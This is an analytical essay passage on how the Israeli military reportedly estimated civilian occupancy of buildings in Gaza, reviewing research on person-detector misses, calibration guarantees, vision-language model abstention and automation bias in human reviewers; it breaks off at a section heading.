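In March 2025 Israel ended a ceasefire and resumed its air strikes. The two sources who spoke to +972 said that in May they noticed the army bombing homes and killing families while recording the homes as empty or nearly empty. One of them, who had worked on Khan Younis in the south, said the whole area was marked green, "and it clearly wasn't."

That month a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor whom the reports do not link to the commander killed in 2023. Nine of her ten children died, and her husband, Hamdi, died of his wounds days later. The military said it had targeted "suspects" and that the area had been evacuated. It also said it was reviewing reports of harm to civilians.

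+972 does not give the army's estimate for the house. If the register listed two parents and ten children, a green rating would have put the estimate at 2.4 people or fewer. The statement about evacuation is the closest link between this strike and the reported method, because it shows that the military treated the district as cleared of civilians. It does not show that an officer did this calculation before the attack.

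The formula cannot fully explain the army's estimates for schools, because a school has no prewar residents to multiply. +972 reports that the army hit at least six schools in Gaza from early May, killing more than 120 people. Displaced families were living in these schools, as others had lived in the workshops in Hawija. At one school, which +972 does not name, three times as many civilians died as the army had estimated were there, so the estimate was too low by a factor of three, or more if any civilians survived. The sources did not explain where the army's figure came from.

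Crowded buildings also stood in places where the army had told people to go. On 31 October 2023, a strike in central Gaza destroyed an apartment building sheltering hundreds of people. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted at least 106 civilians killed, including 54 children, and found no apparent military target. +972 places what is evidently the same building in Nuseirat, south of the evacuation line. On 29 October 2024, an Israeli strike brought down a five-storey building full of displaced people in Beit Lahiya, in the north, which the army had ordered residents to leave. Gaza's health ministry reported at least 93 people dead or missing. A sector figure should have been above the prewar level in Nuseirat and far below it in Beit Lahiya, yet both buildings were packed.

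On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three World Central Kitchen cars and killed seven of the aid group's workers, although the group had coordinated its movements with the military. The operators had seen the people but mistook them for militants. The group's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera reportedly could not pick it out at night. A better count of the people nearby would not have prevented the strike, but a marking visible to a thermal camera, or the approved route displayed on the drone crew's screen, might have. Kingsley reports that the military dismissed two officers over the strike, and that they were the only officers known to have lost their posts over the air campaign.

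### Counting the dead and mapping the displaced

The Times reports that Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That is almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period of any war since it began work a decade earlier.

This does not show that the estimates were wrong. If officers could risk 20 civilians to kill one low-ranking militant, a strike that killed 15 might have matched the estimate in its file. Several of +972's sources attributed the mass killing in Gaza to lenient rules, not mistakes. An earlier source had claimed, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home."

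Five sources told +972 in November 2023 that each file contained a figure for expected deaths. This seems to conflict with later testimony that the model was "not connected to reality", but the two can be partly reconciled, because the figure in a file could be wrong. An officer who saw a figure in every file could easily assume that somebody had counted. Estimates that were too low also let through strikes that exceeded even the generous limits on expected deaths.

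Maps of displacement show where people went, but not which house they entered. In December 2023 the Israeli map covered more than two million people, 80 percent of them displaced. The United Nations' humanitarian office reported that the part of Khan Younis told to evacuate, about a fifth of the city, was sheltering some 50,000 displaced people. An officer with that report would have had good reason to raise the occupancy estimate for every building in that area, but could not have used it to tell whether a given house held 5 people or 50.

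### The Israeli military's account

The military has responded to these reports several times. In a 700-word statement to the Times, it acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the war unprecedented, citing the scale of Hamas's attack, the militants' efforts to hide among civilians and the tunnel network, and said these conditions affected which precautions were feasible. It did not address the questions about the model.

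The Israeli military (IDF) said in a published reply that the newspaper had given the false impression that commanders received "a sweeping authority" to endanger 20 civilians. According to the IDF, every commander must assess for each strike whether the expected harm would be excessive. It said the regulations can shift the authority to approve strikes between levels of command and can require higher approval when the estimate of civilian harm passes certain thresholds. In another reply, the IDF said its directives restrict commanders more than the law of war does and that it examines exceptional incidents.

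In describing its data tools, the IDF says that officers assess collateral damage for each strike individually, never by category, using "all reasonably available information". It says that operational commanders approve attacks and that analysts and software cannot. In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it considers the features of the target, its surroundings and the possible effects on civilians nearby. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told +972 that it examines each target individually.

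Officials also defended the phone map, and one told the Washington Post in December 2023 that the evacuation orders had saved lives. A military spokesperson quoted by +972 said the army had by then held more than 25,000 live phone conversations to warn people. In a later Washington Post report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, two people said estimates of civilian numbers combined drone footage with data on phones connecting to cell towers. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

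Much of this could be true even if the sources' account is too. An officer can assess every strike separately and still take the occupancy figure from a formula. A commander can approve each attack personally without knowing how someone arrived at the file's estimate of two occupants. The accounts conflict directly over whether the estimates used "all reasonably available information". If seven officials and soldiers are right that officers skipped closer checks for lack of time, the question is which checks were reasonable. If drone footage was routinely part of the estimate, the formula was only a starting point. The two people in the Washington Post's account and the 17 in the Times's may have worked in different units or at different stages of the war.

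+972 asked the military about the 2025 claims, and its article carries no reply.

### What anonymous sources can establish

The witnesses had strong reasons to stay anonymous because the military barred serving soldiers and officials from speaking publicly. They were also best placed to explain how occupancy was estimated. A drone video can show that a strike killed a family, but only someone who worked with the target files can say that an officer multiplied 10 by 0.2 to estimate how many people were inside.

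Their account of the method is credible for several reasons. It is specific, and it was much the same in April 2024, December 2024 and mid-2025. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew them. The military demonstrated the phone map, and the data Human Rights Watch found have the same 620 divisions. However, some people may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three reports may not be independent.

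The testimony is weaker on how often officers relied on the formula alone. People troubled by what they saw are more likely to call a journalist than people who thought the system worked, and they remember their worst cases best. At least eight officers told the Times that units differed in how they checked automated intelligence. The claims about 2025 rest on two sources, one of whom described the algorithms with obvious anger. His anger and +972's hostility to the war don't make the description false, but both are reasons to want documents that confirm it.

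*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders without access to the military's systems cannot fully check what the press has reported. The same is true of the military's assurances, which include no figures on how accurate the estimates were.

The military may not have figures on how many civilians its strikes killed. According to 11 officers involved in selecting targets, it rarely tried to count them, even when it reviewed a strike. +972's sources said the army used to listen to relatives' phone calls after an attack to learn who had died, but stopped doing so after strikes on junior militants to save time. Without those counts, nobody in the military could find out if, for example, houses estimated to hold two people usually held ten.

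An outside investigator could still compare estimated with actual occupancy if Israel released the estimates. Groups such as Airwars have collected the names of the dead for many strikes, and relatives can often say who else was in the house. The investigator would have to draw the strikes at random from the military's own list, because starting from the deadliest known cases would leave out strikes on houses that turned out to be empty and so exaggerate the error.

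## Machine tests: what detectors miss and whether they can say so

Officers who estimated that a house in Gaza held two people seldom learned how many were inside. Researchers who test detection software can usually measure recall directly, because someone has already marked every visible person in the test pictures.

None of the tests described here used a military system. The software is mostly public, and the pictures come from rescue exercises, city streets and everyday photographs. Armed forces may have better cameras and more training images, but they also film people who are hiding. The percentages therefore do not transfer to the software a strike cell uses, though the tests are better evidence of which conditions cause misses.

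A detector draws a box around each thing it classifies as a person and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, and the software reports only the boxes above it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also labels more rocks and bushes as people, so a recall figure means little without the number of false detections at the same threshold.

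### Small, still and partly hidden people

A person seen from a drone may cover very few pixels. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) puts the size in thermal drone images at a few tens of pixels or fewer. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, describes a set of beach images in which some people are 2 to 20 pixels across. With so few pixels, small detectors miss many people. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports a recall of 41 percent and a precision of 57 percent for a small model on VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone images with dense city crowds.

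Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a similar small detector, YOLO11n, on 2,898 thermal drone images. It found 54.5 percent of the people, with about one false alarm in every seven images. They also filmed one walker from four heights with an ordinary colour camera and checked how often the walker was among the software's 16 highest-scoring detections. This test is easier than normal reporting, because those 16 may include detections that a threshold would have removed.

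From 117 metres, the result depended almost entirely on how the software processed the picture. The walker was among the top 16 in 2 percent of samples when the software shrank the whole picture to fit its usual input size, and in 92 percent when it cut the picture into 24 tiles and searched each at full resolution. From 9 metres, the tiled version's share was only 4 percent, because a person who fills much of a tile no longer resembles the tiny figures the detector had learned from. An operator who changes height without changing the settings could miss most of the people in view.

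The walker wore red on bright gravel. When a person in ordinary clothes kept still and was seen from 60 metres or higher, lying in the open, sitting at a tree or half under branches, the best version ranked the person in its top 16 in at most 7.5 percent of samples. In a bright vest, the same person made the top 16 in up to 95 percent of samples from 60 metres and 100 percent from 90 metres, but only a third from 117 metres. The groups were small, with 5 to 83 samples each, and pose, height and background changed together, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered most. With so few clips, chance may also have affected the results. Still, the gap between the vest and ordinary clothes is large and agrees with the rescue experiments, in which searchers found white and orange dummies much more easily than green ones.

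*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested how partial cover affects pedestrian detection at street level. On average, the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head. Pedestrians standing with their legs together, as people do when they wait, were also easier to miss. A detector's view from above is mostly heads and shoulders, so the ranking of body parts may differ in aerial images.

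Crowds cause misses in another way. Detectors often draw several boxes around one person, so a clean-up step deletes boxes that overlap heavily. If two people stand close together, this step can delete the correct box around one of them as a duplicate. The 41 percent figure on VisDrone includes this effect but does not separate crowding from small size.

### Darkness, smoke and dust

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) used optical models to simulate haze, glare and low light in two public sets of rescue pictures. HERIDAL shows people in the wilderness from high up, and SARD shows actors playing lost or injured people from lower down. They ran three detectors of different design on both sets, with thresholds chosen on clear pictures and then left unchanged, as they would be in a real flight. The table gives the range across the three detectors at the strongest level of each condition.

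| Condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The strongest low-light level leaves about 1/22 of the original light, which the paper compares to dim dusk. At about a third of the original light, one detector still found 45 percent of the people in the HERIDAL pictures, while another found none. The pictures therefore still contained enough information to find many of the people, but the second detector failed to use it.

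These results call for some caution because they come from a preprint by two authors at a high school and the darkness is artificial, but the code and results are public, so others can rerun the test. The authors also tried one detector on 300 real drone pictures of cities at night, and it found 2 of 759 people. They had no daytime pictures of the same places for comparison, so unfamiliar scenery may account for some of that failure. Training the detector on darkened images raised its recall at the strongest level of artificial darkness from zero to 19 percent, but it still found only 4 people in the real night pictures.

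The low-light results apply only to colour cameras. Thermal detectors have to be tested on thermal images, where YOLO11n still missed almost half the people.

### Unfamiliar places

A detector usually does better on places it has already seen. In the thermal collection, every recording appears to have contributed images to both the training set and the official test set. Venkat and Anjali trained a small detector on the official split and found 32.7 percent of the people. When they kept whole recordings out of training, the share fell to 12.3 percent. They call this comparison exploratory because they chose some of the detector's settings using images that also appear in the held-out recordings. They also had to infer from file numbers which images belonged to the same recording.

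Thresholds set at one location also did not hold at others. The mountain pictures come from 15 locations, which the researchers divided into three groups. For each group, they used one location outside the group to set YOLO11n's threshold so that it allowed a fixed number of false detections, then applied that threshold unchanged within the group. The detector produced 1.7 times as many false detections as planned, and more than three times as many in an earlier run. A crew getting too many false alarms may raise the threshold mid-flight, and recall would then fall by an amount nobody had measured.

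Real searches have been harder still. In 2023, Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy took a detector that had 84 percent recall on HERIDAL and ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker. According to the summary by Venkat and Anjali, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. In 2026, Nathan and colleagues published colour pictures taken from about 300 metres during a police search over forest. A newer detector also failed on them.

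### Children

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that detectors missed children more often than adults, as one would expect because children are smaller. For *Bias Behind the Wheel*, they labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in pictures taken from cars and ran eight detectors on the pictures. On average, the detectors missed 44 percent of the children and 24 percent of the adults. At night, they missed 63 percent of the children and 38 percent of the adults.

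The two best detectors missed only about 5 percent of adults but 26 and 27 percent of children. If a developer reported only overall recall, the figure would mostly reflect how well the detector found adults, who made up 97 percent of the people in the test.

Li and colleagues counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, which are good conditions compared with a drone's view. They link the gap to size, which would also matter from the air, but the study cannot show how large the gap is there, and the detectors are several years old. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal detector for young pedestrians, adds that children also stand out less from their background in thermal images and that few models are designed for them.

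### Places the camera could not see

Software has no list of the people it missed, but it can work out some of the places where it could not have found anyone. The ground outside the sensor footprint is the easiest. A camera pointing straight down from height H with a viewing angle θ covers a strip of flat ground

width = 2H × tan(θ ÷ 2)

From 1,000 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 1,155 metres wide. Zooming in to 10 degrees narrows the strip to 175 metres and leaves about 2 percent of the original area in the picture. A drone records its position and camera direction, so a program can work out what the camera covered during a flight and list the ground it never covered.

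Hills complicate this, since a ridge can hide a slope that lies within the camera's view. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, used a terrain model to work out which points a drone's camera could reach. For each point they added up the detection probability over the flight, c, and estimated the remaining chance of an undetected person there as

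m = m₀ × e^(−c)

where m₀ is the chance before the flight. This is the same curve as in the Coast Guard's search theory. A hidden point has a c of zero and keeps its original chance. The map also shares the Coast Guard's shortcut, so it ranks places correctly but does not give the true probability for a single house.

The team then tested the method with 78 volunteers spread over a mountain in Croatia and reported a "strong indication" that the model matched what happened. Because the organisers had assigned the volunteers their tasks, they knew much better than any targeting staff would how many people there were to find.

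In a city, buildings can block a drone's view of targets on the ground. Hague and Wolek (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment*, use a 3D model of the buildings to find the positions from which a drone could see each point on the road network. They draw a straight line from the point to every position the drone might occupy, and rule out positions where the line passes through a building. They also rule out positions so far away that the target would cover too few pixels. The remaining positions form the point's visibility volume.

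Suppose a drone flies at 100 metres, and the far wall of a ten-metre-high house is 90 metres away horizontally. The line of sight over the top of that wall reaches the ground ten metres behind the house, so the camera would see none of a yard ten metres deep. From the other side of the street, it would see the whole yard. A visibility map marks each square or cube of space as visible or hidden. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) explains that the map is quick to compute because once something blocks a line of sight, everything further along that line is hidden too.

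In Hague and Wolek's model, the sensor returns nothing both when the target is hidden and when it is visible but the software misses it. The map is needed because the geometry distinguishes these cases. Biologists make the same distinction between availability and perception.

Robots face the same problem when they map a building they have never entered, but their maps can mark the space they haven't observed. In an occupancy grid, each small cube of space is labeled occupied, free or unknown. *OA-MPPI* (2026), which presents a method for flying drones past obstacles, explains how a laser assigns the labels. The cube where a beam stops counts as occupied, the cubes it passed through count as free, and every cube that no beam has reached stays unknown. If the beam hits the wall of a house, the air in front of the wall is free and the room behind it is unknown. The method treats the edge between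 free and unknown space as a place from which someone could step out.

A map with only two labels would have to mark that room "empty" or "occupied". The third label, "unknown", avoids that mistake and stays on the map when exploration ends. *EAAE* (2026), a method for exploring unknown buildings by drone, defines a building as fully explored when the only unknown space left is space the sensor cannot reach. A targeting file could use the same rule and still show every closed room as unknown.

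These maps were made for avoiding walls, and two of their features would be dangerous in a file about people. In *EAAE*, the unknown space can only shrink, so a cube that was free ten minutes ago stays free. That works for walls, but a child could have entered the cube since then, so a map for targeting would have to return each cube to "unknown" after some time. The 3D model can also be out of date. Hague and Wolek assume flat ground and solid, upright buildings, and a model like that would not include last month's tents or the gaps that shelling has opened. It would still mark the inside of every intact house as unseen, which is the most important entry for a reviewer and doesn't require much precision.

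A sensor can sometimes reduce the hidden area. In 2021, Schedl and colleagues combined thermal images from many points along a drone's path so that the leaves blurred out and the warm bodies remained visible, and they found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest. The drone flew at walking pace, 35 metres up, over people who kept still. The method depends on gaps between the leaves, so it cannot detect people under a roof.

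### Predicting misses among visible people

Geometry cannot show that the software may have missed someone in plain view, so the software would have to predict its own error. The software assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, so a child it missed has no score.

Often, however, the detector does produce a box but scores it too low to report. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) sorted 15,215 misses by cause. In 68 percent, the software had found the object but scored it below the threshold. In 9 percent, the clean-up step had deleted the box, and in most of the rest the box was badly placed. Only 2 percent of the missed objects had no box. The objects were drones, so the shares may be quite different for people in a courtyard, but the result shows that a detector can have evidence it does not report. A reviewer could ask for the low-scoring boxes around a target before approving a strike.

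Lowering the threshold would have brought back almost nobody in the dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also calculated a score that covers every threshold, and at the strongest low-light level it was 0.01 or less for all three detectors. They propose a much simpler safeguard, a light sensor on the aircraft that warns the operator when the light falls below the level at which the software works.

A more general approach, out-of-distribution detection, measures how far an image differs from the ones the software learned from. It suits unfamiliar conditions, but detectors also miss people in ordinary pictures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested three such methods on everyday photographs, measuring how often each rated a picture with a missed person as riskier than a picture without one. The three methods scored between 52 and 54 percent, compared with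 50 percent for random guessing.

The same researchers then trained a network to recognise a detector's misses. They ran the detector on tens of thousands of photographs and labelled each by whether the detector had missed anybody. The network compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the same picture from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats disagreement as a sign of a miss. It scored 93 on the coin-toss scale.

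They used it as a gate that rejects risky pictures, set to wrongly reject about 5 percent of the pictures in which the detector had missed nobody. The detector had found 84.5 percent of the people in the pictures that passed, compared with 64.3 percent without the gate. The gate improves the figure by setting aside the pictures with the most misses, not by finding more people, so somebody still has to look at the rejected pictures.

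The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar pictures. The paper's conclusion puts recall at about 85 percent for these too, but its results table gives an average of 34.2 percent across six kinds, such as cartoons and sketches, compared with 29.1 percent without the gate. Recall rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent for pictures with rain, snow or fog, the kind closest to a drone's. So the network that predicts misses becomes less reliable in the same conditions as the detector.

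Its warning also applies to the whole picture, which counts as unsafe if the detector missed even one person. *LFA* (2026), which monitors detectors for self-driving cars, labels its training pictures the same way because average accuracy can hide a single missed person. The rule works for a photograph of three people but not for a crowd. If a detector finds nine in ten people, the chance that it finds everyone in a picture of a market with 20 people is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, assuming the misses are independent. Nearly every picture of a busy street would carry the warning, and reviewers would soon ignore it.

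### A limit on the average miss rate

Conformal risk control sets a detector's threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen limit, α. It does not identify which pictures contain misses. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes it as an extension of conformal prediction, a family of methods that give guarantees for any trained model without assumptions about how the model works inside.

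The developer collects n labelled pictures that played no part in training. At each possible threshold, the software's miss rate in a picture is the share of labelled people it failed to report, and the measured miss rate is the average over all n pictures. The developer then chooses the highest threshold at which

n/(n+1) × measured miss rate + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The second term stands for the next picture the software will process in use. Nobody knows its miss rate, so the formula uses the worst case, in which the software misses everyone in it. If the new picture is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss rate is at most the average over all of them. The method also relies on the fact that lowering the threshold can never increase the misses.

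With 500 pictures and a limit of 10 percent, the condition is

500/501 × measured miss rate + 1/501 ≤ 0.10

so the measured miss rate must be at most 0.098. The price of the guarantee is small here. With 50 pictures, the measured rate must be at most 0.082. With nine it must be zero, and with fewer than nine no threshold can give the guarantee.

False alarms are the larger drawback. On the mountain pictures, Venkat and Anjali nearly doubled YOLO11n's false detections, from 0.87 to 1.68 per picture, and recall rose only from 45 to 53 percent. Limiting misses to 10 percent would require 90 percent recall. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) states that the guarantee does not cover false alarms, and gives the example of a detector that mistook the moon for a kite without penalty. It is also possible that no threshold works, because the software never drew a box around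 enough of the people. Some conformal methods keep the threshold fixed and enlarge the boxes until they cover the missed objects. The pictures that matter most here are those without any detections, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that enlarging boxes fails on them because there is no box to enlarge.

The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over pictures, which can mislead when some pictures show crowds. Suppose 90 pictures show one person each and ten show 50 people each. If the software finds everyone in the first 90 and nobody in the crowds, the average miss rate is 10 percent. That meets a 10 percent limit, even though the software missed 500 of the 590 people.

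The guarantee also has two limits that better mathematics cannot remove. The first is that new pictures must resemble the calibration pictures, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A developer could calibrate one of the AegisBench detectors on clear daylight pictures and obtain a valid limit on its misses. At dusk, the same detector with the same threshold might find nobody, even though the mathematics was correct. To cover a besieged town, the developer would need labelled pictures from that town, or one very like it, taken at the same height, season and hour, with people behaving as they do under bombardment, and very few such collections can exist.

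The other limit is that the method counts misses only among the people somebody marked, and labellers normally work from the same pictures as the software. Suppose labellers mark the 40 people visible in a street but not the 20 indoors. At a miss rate of 10 percent, the software reports 36 of the 40. It has missed 24 of the 60 people actually there, or 40 percent, and the guarantee still holds. Labels can also contain cruder errors. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* traces some of its failures to inconsistent labelling, including a statue marked as a person.

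A test with volunteers could close part of this gap if the organisers placed some of them indoors and counted them as present. The software would miss everyone indoors, so if a third of the volunteers were under roofs, no detection threshold could keep the miss rate within a 10 percent limit. That result would be accurate, but unwelcome to anyone hoping to buy a certified system.

### Asking a vision-language model

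Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, so a reviewer could ask one whether anybody is in the yard. A useful model would decline to answer when the picture does not contain the evidence.

Current models do not reliably say when they cannot see enough to answer. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) gave models questions about where things are, some of them unanswerable because an object blocked the view. It measured how many of the unanswerable questions each model declined, and how many of its refusals were justified. No model exceeded 55 percent on both measures. For example, suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model scores 50 percent on both measures. It would decline 20 of the unanswerable questions and 20 answerable ones, and would answer the other 20 unanswerable questions despite the blocked view.

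Older models did worse. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that LLaVA, an open model, picked an answer in 99 percent of cases when unanswerable questions came with a list of options, and mostly picked the first option. The pictures were surreal and the model is dated, so the figure is weak evidence about today's systems. But a form with boxes only for "civilians present" and "no civilians present" would put a model in the same position, and a third box for "cannot tell" would be easy to add.

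Tests of whether a model can recognize unanswerable questions are easy to get wrong. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes an earlier test that made questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in tables. A program given only the image, without the question, could identify the unanswerable ones more than 99 percent of the time, so a model could score well by detecting the edits. The paper builds its own test from unedited photographs in which the evidence is missing for natural reasons. It also criticizes the many tests that ask models directly whether a question can be answered. A reviewer in a hurry will ask how many people are in the yard, and a model that can identify unanswerable questions when asked to may still give a number.

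Knowing the reason for a refusal would also help a drone crew, which can turn the camera if the problem is framing. *VB* (2026), the Visibility Benchmark, asks models why something cannot be seen, for instance because an object is in the way or because it lies outside the frame. It then makes small changes to the picture and checks that the model changes its judgement only when the evidence has changed.

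*TDBench* (2025) placed simulated cameras between 5 and 150 metres above the same city scenes and found that the models' accuracy generally fell as the camera rose.

The most common question is whether anyone is inside a building, and handling it does not require the model's judgement. A visibility map already marks the interior as unseen, so a program could block any answer about it before the model produces one.

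## Human experiments: what people overlook when a machine has not flagged it

A detector that misses half the people in a picture would do less harm if the person at the screen found them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people notice what a machine misses, mostly with cockpit instruments and medical scans. They can count misses exactly because they planted the items themselves. In all of these experiments the missed item was visible on the screen, so the results are relevant to the child in the Kabul courtyard but not to a family under a roof.

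### Events the aid did not announce

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flying task that 80 students performed. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

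| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that it did not announce (any response counted) | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 (35%) | No instruction given |

The second row shows what Skitka calls omission errors, in which people miss something because the aid did not report it. The third row shows commission errors, in which people follow the aid although better information contradicts it. Together they make up automation bias.

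The students underestimated the aid, believing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They still missed two in five of the events it did not announce. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more of these events.

The aid raised the total number of events handled correctly from 83.7 to 88.7, but that gain depends on the aid rarely failing. If both groups kept the success rates in the first two rows, the aid would do more harm than good once it missed more than about a quarter of events. The small detector tested on thermal drone images missed almost half the people. The comparison is rough, because a crew with an aid that poor might notice and start searching for themselves.

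### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. A person watching the picture complies with the software by looking closely at every box it draws, and relies on it by skipping the parts without boxes.

False alarms reduce compliance, the willingness to act on an alert, because an operator who checks ten flagged boxes and finds only bushes will stop checking. Misses should also reduce reliance, the willingness to trust the machine when it flags nothing, but only if the operator learns of them, and a miss leaves nothing on the screen to check. Experiments with alerting systems have found that false alarms disrupt people's use of them more than misses do. Strike cells seldom learn whom they missed, so their reliance could stay high even if the software misses many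 people.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a decision-support system that militaries use for real targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. The experiments tested for automation bias and found the opposite, algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice. One of the researchers writes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, that participants approved strikes more readily on the word of a human intelligence officer than on the system's output. This reluctance was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high, and features that explained the system's output reduced it.

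This is good evidence against the common claim that officers approve whatever a machine proposes. People often make that claim without data, according to the article. But the participants were deciding whether to act on something the system had shown them, so the experiment measured compliance. An officer can distrust a recommendation to bomb a house and still assume a yard is empty because it looks empty on the screen, much as Skitka's students doubted their aid and missed events anyway. The officers' caution also depended on a high estimate of collateral damage. If the estimate leaves out the family next door, the case looks like the low-damage cases, in which participants were less wary of the machine.

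*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public of similar age and education in a hypothetical target identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The task tests how people respond to advice, rather than to the absence of an alert. The paper notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in the armed forces. No published experiment seems to have shown officers footage in which the software had missed a civilian and counted how many noticed.

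### Marked targets and unexpected ones

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in simulated terrain while matching the terrain to a map. The display cued some of the targets. In experiments of this kind, a cue helped people find the targets they expected and drew their attention away from the ones they didn't.

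In one version the landscape sometimes contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to report ahead of the ordinary targets. They were still more likely to detect whatever they expected to see. The loss in detection was smaller when the cue stayed attached to a place in the landscape instead of sitting in the middle of the viewer's display, and smaller still on a handheld screen. Pilots reading instruments projected into their forward view have similarly missed obstacles on the runway. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else.

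A child in a courtyard is like the nuclear device in these experiments. Everybody in the cell would agree that the child matters more than the next movement of a suspect's car, but they may miss the child because they are watching the car. The experiments were small and used a simulated landscape rather than drone video, so they are much better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

### Rare targets

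People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of missed targets rose from 7 percent when half the pictures contained a target to 16 percent when one in ten did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People searching for something rare give up sooner and want more evidence before they say they have found it. Even trained readers missed a known cancer 30 percent of the time when researchers slipped the mammogram into a clinic's normal workload.

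Someone who scans many compounds for a few seconds each may rarely see a civilian on screen, even in a besieged city where many remain. If what watchers see sets their expectations, the few visible civilians become harder to notice when most stay indoors. Nobody seems to have tested this with drone footage.

Software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans helps people find what it marks correctly but makes them more likely to miss what it doesn't mark. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, cite laboratory work in which people with a faulty aid missed more cancers than people without one, and a study in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in areas the software had not marked. The software can still improve accuracy overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a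 2023 study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

### Training, warnings and accountability

Most remedies that researchers have tried act on compliance and have done little for unflagged events. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some learned about omission and commission errors beforehand, some were told that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Learning about the errors cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but omission errors stayed at about 1.9 out of six, or 31 percent, in every condition. The prompt was unlikely to reduce omission errors because it could appear only when the aid had announced something.

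Holding people accountable has had similar results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful people may simply feel more responsible. BrainFacts reports that in a hiring task with AI, stressing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help either, but showing them several separate ratings instead of one overall score did.

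The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A member of a strike cell could similarly be sincere but wrong in recalling an empty yard, which is a reason to give chat logs and video more weight than later interviews.

Kunar and Watson tested warnings on people with no medical training, who searched mammograms in which a red box marked 60 percent of the cancers. The other cancers either had no box or had one in the wrong place. A mild warning that the boxes could cause mistakes had no effect. A strong warning that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place, but not when there was no box. When the researchers repeated the test with cancers in one image in ten instead of one in two, the strong warning reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses of either kind.

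None of these warnings gave a miss rate. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* comes closest, because its radiologists knew how often the software raised false alarms. They allowed for this when the software reported a cancer but ignored it when the software reported none. Ignoring it was not a serious mistake, because the chance that a negative result is wrong depends mainly on how often the software misses cancers. It is therefore still unclear whether a reviewer would use a miss rate well, and few people could supply one in a war.

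### A first look without the marks

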